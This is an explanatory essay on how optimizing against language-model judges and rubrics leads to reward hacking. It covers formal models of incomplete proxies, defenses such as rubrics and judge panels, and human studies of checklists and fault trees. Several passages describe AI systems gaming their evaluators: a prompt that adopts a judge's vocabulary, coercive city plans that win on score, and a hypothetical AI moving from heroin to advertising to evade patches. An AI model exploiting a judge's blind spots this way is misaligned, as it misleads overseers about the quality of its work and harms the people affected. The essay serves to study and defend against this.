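# Rubrics, Checklists and Judge Panels as Defenses Against Exploiting What a Judge Ignores

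## How optimization exploits what a judge ignores, and three defenses

A language-model judge is a language model that scores another system's work, such as an essay, a medical answer or a plan. It receives the work and scoring instructions, and returns a number or a verdict. People who do this job are also called judges. According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), developers turned to models because careful human rating is expensive and hard to scale. The paper also reviews known faults in these judges, including a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the order in which answers appear.

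Developers use a judge's score both to measure finished work and to steer work in progress. In reinforcement learning, they train a model, called the policy, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In best-of-n selection, a system drafts n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, the score becomes a target, although it is only a proxy, or stand-in, for what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between an output's true value and its proxy score the proxy gap, and notes that a policy trained on a model's judgments inherits that model's blind spots.

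When an outcome affects many people, it is unclear what the judge should estimate, since people may like an outcome because they have not noticed its side effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 in response to this kind of difficulty. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes it, people's current wishes are often confused, biased or ignorant, so a very capable AI should work out what humanity would want with more knowledge, wisdom and time to deliberate. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models takes a similar approach. If there is no universal ethics or privileged consensus, Anthropic wants Claude to follow ideals such as honesty and care for all stakeholders, refined through reflection that people committed to those ideals would endorse. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, accepts the idealized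 target but objects that Yudkowsky's version requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. Developers can already check part of this standard against outside facts.

A judge gives developers an easy way to estimate whether informed people, after reflection, would approve of an outcome. Its answer is a guess that depends on which features of the outcome it weighs. An ignored consideration is anything that affects how good the outcome is without affecting the score.

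### A city plan under stronger and stronger search

Suppose a city asks a system to draft a ten-year plan. A judge rates each draft from 0 to 100 on income, health and reported satisfaction, and averages the ratings. Suppose also that informed residents, on reflection, would give as much weight to their freedom to refuse what the plan requires of them, and to the interests of later generations, as to each of the judge's three criteria. The system drafts many plans and submits the one with the highest score.

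| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts searched | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Income | 60 | 74 | 88 |
| Health | 62 | 68 | 85 |
| Reported satisfaction | 64 | 71 | 91 |
| Freedom to refuse | 70 | 65 | 10 |
| Later generations | 60 | 20 | 8 |
| Judge's score (first three) | 62 | 71 | 88 |
| Average of all five | 63.2 | 59.6 | 56.4 |

Plan A resembles what cities usually do. Under Plan B, the city borrows heavily and delays repairing its water mains, which frees money for wages and clinics now. Under Plan C, the city moves households next to employers whether or not they agree, makes clinic visits compulsory, and sells its groundwater. Residents who object leave before the survey, so reported satisfaction also rises.

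Any harm is a side effect of the search for a higher score. Voluntary clinics miss the people who decline to come, so making attendance compulsory raises the health rating. Selling groundwater now raises current income. If the judge ignores personal choice and future water supply, the system can sacrifice them to improve what the judge does score, without lowering its score.

Optimization pressure is how hard a system searches or trains for a higher score. More pressure makes rare drafts more likely to appear. If the system produces a plan as coercive as Plan C once in 100,000 attempts, the chance of getting at least one is 0.01 percent in ten drafts and about 1 percent in a thousand. A million drafts almost certainly include several. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes three ways of applying this pressure: training a model's weights, selecting among its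 outputs and revising its prompt.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy while making the real goal worse, as happens between Plan A and Plan C. In a milder failure, the proxy rises but the real goal doesn't change. Wahi reports a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the model's stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change. Errors in a score matter only when they change which plan wins. If a judge overrates every plan by ten points, the ranking stays the same.

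The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". A post on the Alignment Forum, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, observes that this claim is likely true when a system maximizes the scored variables and pushes them to unusual values, but less obvious when those variables need only reach plausible ones. For example, a city that accepted the first draft scoring above 60 might well get Plan A. For a loss to occur, the ignored consideration must also trade off against a scored one, and a theorem on omitted attributes gives conditions under which the loss is certain.

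### Three defenses

The most direct defense is to make the judge list what is at stake before it scores anything. The judge names everyone the plan affects, including current residents, people who would have to move, neighboring towns and those born later. For each party, it writes down what the plan could change, such as income, safety or the ability to say no. It then assesses the plan entry by entry and gives an overall score with the list in view. If "residents who do not want to move" appears on the list, Plan C should lose points. However, the judge writes the list itself, so if it overlooks later generations when scoring, it may also leave them off the list. Even when an entry is on the list, the final score may not reflect it.

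Scoring against a rubric fixes the criteria in advance and takes the weighing out of the judge's hands. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a checklist is a rubric of yes-or-no items. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a procedure that later work often follows. For each prompt, a strong model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a judge can check separately. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers convert the labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrase pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the weight by steering clear of the fault. A judge in the role of verifier then decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted average:

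score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. In a variant, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, so the model again weighs the criteria itself. Rubrics are now used beyond research papers, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for several production models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.

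With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, a small rubric for the city might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises household income by the target amount | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Lowers preventable deaths | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Raises reported satisfaction | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Includes a timetable and a budget | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| Avoids forcing residents who object to take part | 0.9 | yes | no |
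| Score | 3.9 in total | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 | 3.0 / 3.9 = 0.77 |

Coercion now costs points, and the coercive plan still wins.

A judge panel has several judges score the same plan separately, in the hope that one will weigh what another ignores. A fixed rule then combines their scores, and the choice of rule can change which plan wins. Suppose two of three judges look only at income, health and satisfaction, while the third weighs all five considerations. Averaging gives Plan C 77.5 and Plan A 62.4, so one attentive judge is not enough to stop Plan C. Taking the lowest score gives Plan C 56.4 and Plan A 62, so Plan A wins. However, this stricter rule also means that one judge's mistake can make a good plan lose. Neither rule helps when every judge ignores the same thing, which is why *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how strongly judges' errors correlate as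 well as how much pooling helps.

### Missing, misjudged and misweighted

No criterion in the city rubric mentions later generations. A version of Plan C that left the groundwater alone would earn the same score, so the search would not favor it. Writing a rubric may even widen such gaps. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that a rubric, by defining what judges attend to, allows them to ignore everything else.

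A consideration on the list can also go unprotected if the verifier misjudges it. Suppose Plan C adds that residents "may file an objection at any time", though the city will move them anyway. A careless verifier could count this as avoiding force, and Plan C would then score a perfect 1.00. Shan and Shao describe the general problem, in which a policy satisfies a criterion's literal wording but violates its meaning.

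The result also depends on how the criteria are weighted. In the table, the verifier makes no mistakes, and Plan C wins because meeting the income target earns 1.0 while avoiding coercion earns 0.9. If the city doubled the weight on coercion to 1.8, Plan A would score 0.79 and Plan C 0.63. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up the points, which lets easy points make up for a failure on the one thing that matters. In its medical example, a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as a correct decision about emergency care, which is far harder to produce. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that a verifier that gives graded scores may separate good from bad widely on one criterion and narrowly on another. If meeting the income criterion raises its score from 0.05 to 0.95 and respecting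 refusals raises its score only from 0.4 to 0.6, income counts four and a half times as much.

This division resembles an older one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites 2022 work by Pan and colleagues that sorts proxy errors into misweighting, ontological errors (roughly, measuring the right concept by the wrong quantity) and scope errors (measuring over too narrow a domain, such as only the next ten years).

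A missing criterion is formally the same as one with a weight of zero, but the repairs differ. Someone has to think of a missing criterion, whereas a different formula can fix the weights and a better verifier can fix misjudgment. Researchers can also tell these failures apart by changing one thing at a time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) keep the responses and the rubric fixed and swap in stronger verifiers, so any change in score comes from misjudgment. They then ask strong judges to compare responses with and without the rubric, which exposes faults in the rubric but does not separate a missing criterion from a badly weighted one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* helps separate the two by keeping the wording of the criteria fixed and changing only how they combine.

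### When a defense reduces the loss and when it moves it

Adding a criterion usually improves outcomes on that criterion, but this is weak evidence that they improved overall. A defense therefore reduces the problem if total loss, measured by an outside evaluation, is smaller with the defense than without it at equal optimization pressure. It only moves the problem if the loss is just as large but falls on other considerations.

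In the city example, search without any defense ends at Plan C, which averages 6.8 points below Plan A across all five considerations. Suppose the city adds freedom to refuse to the judge's ratings and searches a million drafts again. The winner might rate 70 on income, 68 on health, 69 on satisfaction, 75 on freedom and 0 on later generations. Its four-part score from the judge is 70.5, higher than any earlier plan would get, but its average across all five is 56.4, the same as Plan C's. The total loss is unchanged, but it now falls on future residents instead of present ones. Alternatively, the winner might rate 76, 74, 76, 70 and 6, for an average of 60.4. The defense would then have reduced the total loss from 6.8 points to 2.8, though later generations would do slightly worse than under Plan C.

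The comparison needs equal optimization pressure because a defense can look good merely by slowing the search. If listing every affected party takes so long that the city can consider only a thousand drafts, a milder plan may win just because there were fewer drafts. With best-of-n selection, researchers can hold the number of drafts fixed. Comparing selection with training is harder. One possible measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or how far a system's outputs have shifted from their original distribution. Wahi cites a proof that for best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten drafts and 12.8 for a million. But Wahi also shows that this divergence alone does not rank methods by vulnerability, since a small shift can be enough when an exploit is already close to the system's ordinary behavior.

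The outside evaluation has to be independent of the score being optimized. Mahmoud and colleagues use rubric-free judgment, an overall rating from judges who don't see the rubric. In one medical experiment, it led to the opposite conclusion from the rubric-based score about whether training had helped. They treat their panel of strong models as a better reference, not as the truth, because its members may share faults with the judges they are checking. In the city example, if the outside raters also gave no weight to later generations, they would score the plan that leaves those generations nothing at 70.5 and Plan A at 64, and would wrongly report that the defense had worked.

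## Mathematical models of incomplete objectives

To tell whether a defense reduces a loss or only moves it elsewhere, researchers have to add up everything people care about, which is hard to do for a real city or medical answer. In a mathematical model, they can define what people value, give the optimizer only part of it, and calculate what happens to the rest.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a model that later work has extended and criticized. A state of the world has L attributes, such as income, health and future water supply. People's utility, meaning how good the state is for them, rises with every attribute. An AI system receives a proxy that depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L. The remaining attributes are the ignored considerations. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so more of one eventually means less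 of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The system changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy score is as high as possible.

By Theorem 1, if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The system could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, spend the freed resources on a listed attribute, and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

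In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation platform care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They include only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, the proxy keeps rising, but true utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two attributes they include.

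The floor may be tolerable, so reaching it need not be a disaster. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, however low, optimizing any incomplete proxy will end at or below that level if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor and the problem is compact. Compactness means that, for any utility level, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level.

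*Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a case without compactness, in which utility is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. A unit of resources always does more good when spent on y than on x, so the system can keep moving resources from x to y without doing any harm. Diminishing returns usually rule out such cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if, among other conditions, the benefit of spending more on an attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows.

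### Four attributes and one budget

A small calculation shows how much the floor matters. Suppose a city cares about income, health, freedom to refuse and future water supply, and its utility is the sum of the four values, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄. The resource limit is

exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) ≤ 4

An attribute with value s uses exp(s) units of a four-unit budget. One unit gives an attribute a value of 0, and doubling its share adds 0.69 to that value. The best plan gives one unit to each of the four attributes, for a total utility of 0. The problem is compact in the sense that no attribute can exceed 1.39, so if one falls far enough, the other three cannot make up for it.

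Now suppose the proxy adds up only three listed attributes, and the fourth has a floor of −1. The fourth falls to −1 by Theorem 1, where it still uses exp(−1), or 0.37 units. The listed attributes split the other 3.63 units. Each gets 1.21 units and has a value of 0.19, so total utility is 3 × 0.19 − 1, or −0.43. The other cases work the same way.

| Attributes listed | Utility if omitted attributes can fall to −1 | Utility if they can fall to −10 |
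|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.94 | −28.6 |
| 2 | −1.02 | −18.6 |
| 3 | −0.43 | −9.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Longer lists help in both columns, and in this model they can never hurt, provided the listed attributes are weighted correctly. After an attribute is added, the system can still choose its old final state, and it will switch only to one with a higher total across the longer list. Everything still off the list was already at its minimum, so it cannot get worse.

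This is consistent with the earlier city plan, in which adding freedom to refuse left the total loss unchanged. The first search had left later generations at 8 out of 100, so the next search could still lower that to 0. Loss can move to another omitted attribute only while that attribute is above its floor, so it shifts only when a search stops early, as real searches do.

The table also shows that a longer list can give a worse result. A two-item list gives −1.02 if both omitted attributes have a floor of −1, while a three-item list gives −9.1 if its one omitted attribute has a floor of −10. Someone writing a rubric may do better to ask which omission could do the most harm than to add more criteria of the same kind.

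### When people end up worse off than before

Theorem 2 relies on low floors, and Neth objects that real floors may be high enough to prevent a loss. In one of Neth's examples, utility is the sum of two attributes and the proxy is just one of them. Fully optimizing the proxy brings utility to about 4.25, which is worse for people who started at 6 but better for those who started at 4.

Neth also considers compactness too strict, because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, Theorem 2 doesn't apply, but optimizing the proxy can still push the omitted attributes to their lowest values and leave people worse off.

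Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Fully optimizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible states keep some omitted attribute above its floor. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy is guaranteed to miss the best outcome, but it might still leave people better off than they are today.

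Suppose the list for the four-attribute city omits only water, and the floor is −1. Actual Balance holds if the city's utility today is above −0.43. A city that starts at −2 does not satisfy this condition and would gain from every list in the table's −1 column. An incomplete rubric is therefore most dangerous when performance on the attributes it omits is already good. For example, a rubric that omits honesty can do more harm to a model that already gives honest answers than to one that often misleads people.

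### A complete list with the wrong weights

Neth points out that a proxy can include every attribute and still oversimplify how they combine, for example by adding them up without weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this kind of error in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their "tradeoff proxy" rises with every attribute people care about but may trade one attribute for another at a different rate than people would.

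Theorem 6.1 covers cases in which each attribute has a bounded range of values. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Some tradeoff proxy leads a sufficiently powerful optimizer to a result that people would rate at η or lower exactly when they would rate at least one state on this frontier that low.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its designers train it to value the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. Some proxies that rise with both attributes are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum. This point is on the frontier because satisfaction cannot rise unless the number of meals falls.

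In the four-attribute city, the frontier includes the plan that spends as much as possible on income and leaves the other three attributes at their floors. A proxy can therefore list all four attributes and still give −1.94 or −28.6, the same result as a proxy that lists only income.

Giving an attribute too little weight can be much better than omitting it, but only if the attribute's floor is low enough. Suppose income, health and freedom each have a weight of 1, and water has a weight of 0.1 when it should also have 1. The optimizer divides the budget in proportion to the weights, so water gets 0.13 units. If water's utility has a floor of −10, total utility is −1.28, compared with −9.1 when water is omitted. If the floor is −1, water falls to its floor at any weight below about 0.30, so a weight of 0.1 doesn't help.

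Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a simplified objective is safe. They call a proxy unhackable if no change that raises it can lower the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans some or all of three rooms:

- **Omissions:** Suppose every room is worth 1. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is safe. If it leaves out the bedroom too, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone, worth 1, to cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.
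- **Equal weights:** Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. Counting clean rooms is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, it no longer is, because the attic and bedroom together count as two rooms but are worth only 2.5.

These proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, each room is worth 1, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises to 1 but its true reward falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, across all possible policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same value.

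For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, however, there is an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking exactly nor treats all the policies as equal. This is mildly encouraging for best-of-n selection, because the number of drafts is finite, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular rubric is such a proxy.

Both papers prove that bad cases exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Cross and colleagues make the same point about another of their results, which shows that a proxy can rank the worst outcome highest however rare and small its disagreements with human values are. They construct such a proxy by adding a thin spike at the worst outcome, and concede that it is not very natural. Estimating how likely such a proxy is would require a probability distribution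 over the proxies that training produces. They think a preference for simple functions is a natural choice, but the estimate would depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

The spike still matters for verifiers. A verifier that judges 99.99 percent of drafts correctly may be wrong about the highest-scoring draft, because a strong search selects for high scores whether or not they are correct.

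### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure.

One of their models describes a building contractor who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured qualities. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor neglect them entirely, so the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

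This result assumes that contractors willingly do some work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to avoid training it on an incomplete rubric and rely on what it learned earlier, which is reasonable only if the model already performs well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the answer changes when tasks help each other. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, and the worker does some of both, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

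B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the marginal benefits of measured and unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose both benefits are 1. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a full unit, the best bonus is zero. If it makes unmeasured work easier and adds half a unit of it, the best bonus rises to 1.5.

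In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, all attributes compete because they use the same resources. Criteria for a written answer need not compete in this way. A criterion that rewards the correct dose of a drug may teach a policy to recall medical facts more carefully, which would also improve the accuracy of facts that no criterion mentions. A criterion that rewards extra detail is more likely to hurt, because detail takes up space and creates chances for error. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI, points to one advantage AI has over the workplace, the unusually transparent structure of its performance measure. Developers can read a rubric before training and look for criteria that would draw effort away from something the rubric omits.

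### Patching one failure at a time

In the four-attribute city, adding water to the list completely solves the water problem. Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy" argument is a reason to expect real additions to help less. When designers forbid a bad strategy, the system may next choose the most similar strategy that the ban doesn't cover.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI system whose goal is human happiness. Each patch its programmers make works until the system discovers more options. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalize this, it turns to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it starts to design a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying humans, then running an advertising campaign for voluntary use.

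The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must search for whatever achieves its goal, so that an alternative can succeed for the same reason as the forbidden strategy. Second, the options must be too complex for anyone to check all the alternatives. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition, because anyone can inspect the whole board, so a ban on the center square leaves no near-equivalent. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value.

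City planning satisfies all three conditions. If a rubric penalizes forced relocation, a plan could call for closing schools and bus routes in districts where people refuse to move, and their departure would then count as voluntary. If the rubric also penalized closing schools, the plan could still pressure residents by closing clinics or cutting off water.

In a comment on the Arbital page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing a goal while penalizing a few bad solutions looks doomed, but thought people were unlikely to build such a system. Rubrics with pitfall criteria come fairly close to it. One advantage they have over the penalties in the story is that a language model can apply a broad criterion such as "avoids coercion" to cases its author never imagined, though this helps only when the verifier recognizes those cases as coercion. Arbital suggests approving a limited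 set of strategies instead of forbidding bad ones, which would be safer but also exclude good plans nobody had thought of.

### Where rubrics depart from the models

The proofs by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require a proxy that always rewards more of each listed attribute. A yes-or-no criterion doesn't meet this condition, because once a plan reaches its income target, extra income doesn't raise its score. The system then has no incentive to sell groundwater for more income.

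How much protection this gives depends on the targets. Suppose the rubric requires only that income, health and freedom each reach 0.1 in the four-attribute city. They use 3.32 units, which leaves 0.68 for water, and total utility can be as high as −0.08. If the targets are 0.25, the listed attributes need 3.85 units, the water attribute cannot exceed −1.91, and total utility is at best −1.16. Even with modest targets, the rubric does not reward spending the leftover budget on water, so a plan that wastes the water supply may earn the same full marks as one that preserves it.

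Real optimization also stops well short of the limit that the theorems describe. They don't show how quickly a process reaches that limit, and a proxy may do good on the way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behavior is safe, because serious harm takes skill. In the paper's example of an AI system that maintains the software for an energy grid, a system acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted. Limiting capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

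Cross and colleagues recommend exploring quantilizers, which limit optimization by picking at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the very best. Suppose, as before, that one draft in 100,000 is as coercive as Plan C and that such drafts get the highest scores. A quantilizer choosing from the top 1 percent would submit one about once in a thousand tries. A system that takes the best of a million drafts would almost certainly submit one.

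### Holding attributes fixed and revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies from their model by also assuming that returns don't increase and costs don't fall as attributes grow. If the city now spends 1.6 units on income, 1.2 on health, 0.8 on freedom and 0.4 on water, its total utility is −0.49. The proxy can list only two attributes.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the system to change anything that the proxy omits. If the list contains freedom and water, the system can only divide their 1.2 units more evenly, which raises utility to −0.37. Without the restriction, utility under the same list would end at −1.02 or −18.6, depending on the floors. More generally, Proposition 2 shows that while the omitted attributes stay constant, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a large and unknown set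 of attributes is hard to protect. Proposals for protecting one usually limit how much the system may change the world overall. A rough equivalent in training is to penalize a policy for moving away from the original model's outputs.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy as the state changes. Theorem 3 relies on an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on it. In this city, sensitivity is 1 divided by the amount of the budget spent on the attribute, which gives 2.5 for water, 1.25 for freedom, 0.83 for health and 0.63 for income. If the proxy lists the most sensitive attributes, small gains on it also raise utility, provided the system does not damage the omitted attributes for no benefit. Moving 0.2 units from health to freedom raises utility from −0.49 to −0.45. Moving another 0.2 cancels the gain, so someone has to revise the list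 before that happens.

Proposition 4 extends this to repeated revisions. If the system changes the world slowly enough for people to update the proxy, utility keeps rising until the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as those on the list. Combining both remedies works even better. At each revision, people list the most and least sensitive attributes and hold the others fixed. In the example, income and water first move to one unit each, then health and freedom do the same, and the city reaches the best possible utility of 0.

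Neth objects that revising a proxy requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and that people who could do this would hardly need a proxy. Researchers who revise rubrics during training face the same problem, since they can add only what a person or model has noticed. Using several proxies at once, as a judge panel does, has the same limit.

Neth suggests the less demanding rule of optimizing the best available proxy until things get worse, then looking for a better one. People need to know only whether utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell. Something other than the optimization may cause the change, and harm may appear late. A city that sells its groundwater could look better off for years before its wells run dry.

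## Studies of people working from lists

Mathematical models treat the judge as a fixed formula, so adding an attribute to the list changes only the score. With a human judge, the list may also change how the person thinks. Psychologists, surgeons and economists studied this long before anyone used language models as judges, and they found several effects. A list can remind people of things they know but forget. It can also lead them to underestimate whatever it leaves out, even when nobody rewards them for following it. When someone rewards the listed items, people may put less effort into everything else.

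### Reasons a car won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks such as a leak from a nuclear waste store. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) tested whether people notice when branches are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main results.

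College students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, then estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches. Every group's instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

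Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0 percent of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8 percent to other problems. A group that saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8 percent to other problems, but its average was 14.0 percent. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

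| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Correct share | Part of the missing share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The "correct" share is only what similar people estimated when they saw the full tree, so the test measures consistency, not knowledge of cars. People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent.

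Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students were. The mechanics look more sensitive than that in the last column, though it compares only 16 of them with 13 others who saw the full tree. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not correct fully for missing branches.

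In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An incomplete list of dangers can therefore make the whole system seem safer. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar problem with dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that average yearly losses can rise.

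Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two. A rubric with equally weighted criteria counts a concern twice if it appears as two criteria. The finding suggests that splitting a concern could also give it more weight when a judge looks at the rubric but gives only one overall rating.

The original explanation for these results was availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested it against two others. One was ambiguity. If a cause could belong to several branches, people may assign it to one they can still see. The other was credibility, because people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Their results supported availability and showed that ambiguity makes the underestimation worse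 when categories overlap, but they could not trace any of it to credibility.

These explanations call for different fixes. If misplaced trust were the cause, telling judges that the rubric is incomplete might be enough, but the students had received such a warning and still made the error. Clearer categories should reduce ambiguity. Availability is harder to fix, because something has to bring the missing causes to mind. One option is to have judges write down what matters before they see the rubric.

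An ordinary rubric gives no weight to anything it omits, even if the judge thinks it matters, so the fault-tree results matter more for rubrics with a catch-all criterion such as "avoids other serious harms". Suppose the unlisted considerations deserve 46.8 percent of the total weight, but the rubric's author gives the catch-all only 14 percent, as the first group of students did. A plan that is perfect on every named criterion and fails on everything else would score 86 out of 100 when it deserves 53.

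Availability is a theory about human memory, so language models may not make the same error for the same reason. But they may inherit a related bias from the text they learn from. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged accidents to cause as many deaths as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two American newspapers carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did. People's estimates closely followed the newspapers' coverage, though Slovic and colleagues caution that public opinion may also shape what newspapers print. A model that lists affected parties from memory could similarly favor those that writers discuss most. Researchers can check for this by auditing the rubrics models write.

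### Checklists in operating rooms

Unlike the students, surgical teams have something to gain from their list, because it contains steps they already know they should take. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. The team stops before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At each stop, members confirm items aloud, such as the patient's identity, any known allergy and a complete count of sponges and needles.

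The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

Some of the improvement probably came from teams forgetting fewer steps and doing fewer of them late. All eight hospitals already had antibiotics, but before the checklist only 56 percent of patients who needed them received them at the right time. Afterward, 83 percent did. At one hospital this figure rose from 29.8 to 96.2 percent, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent.

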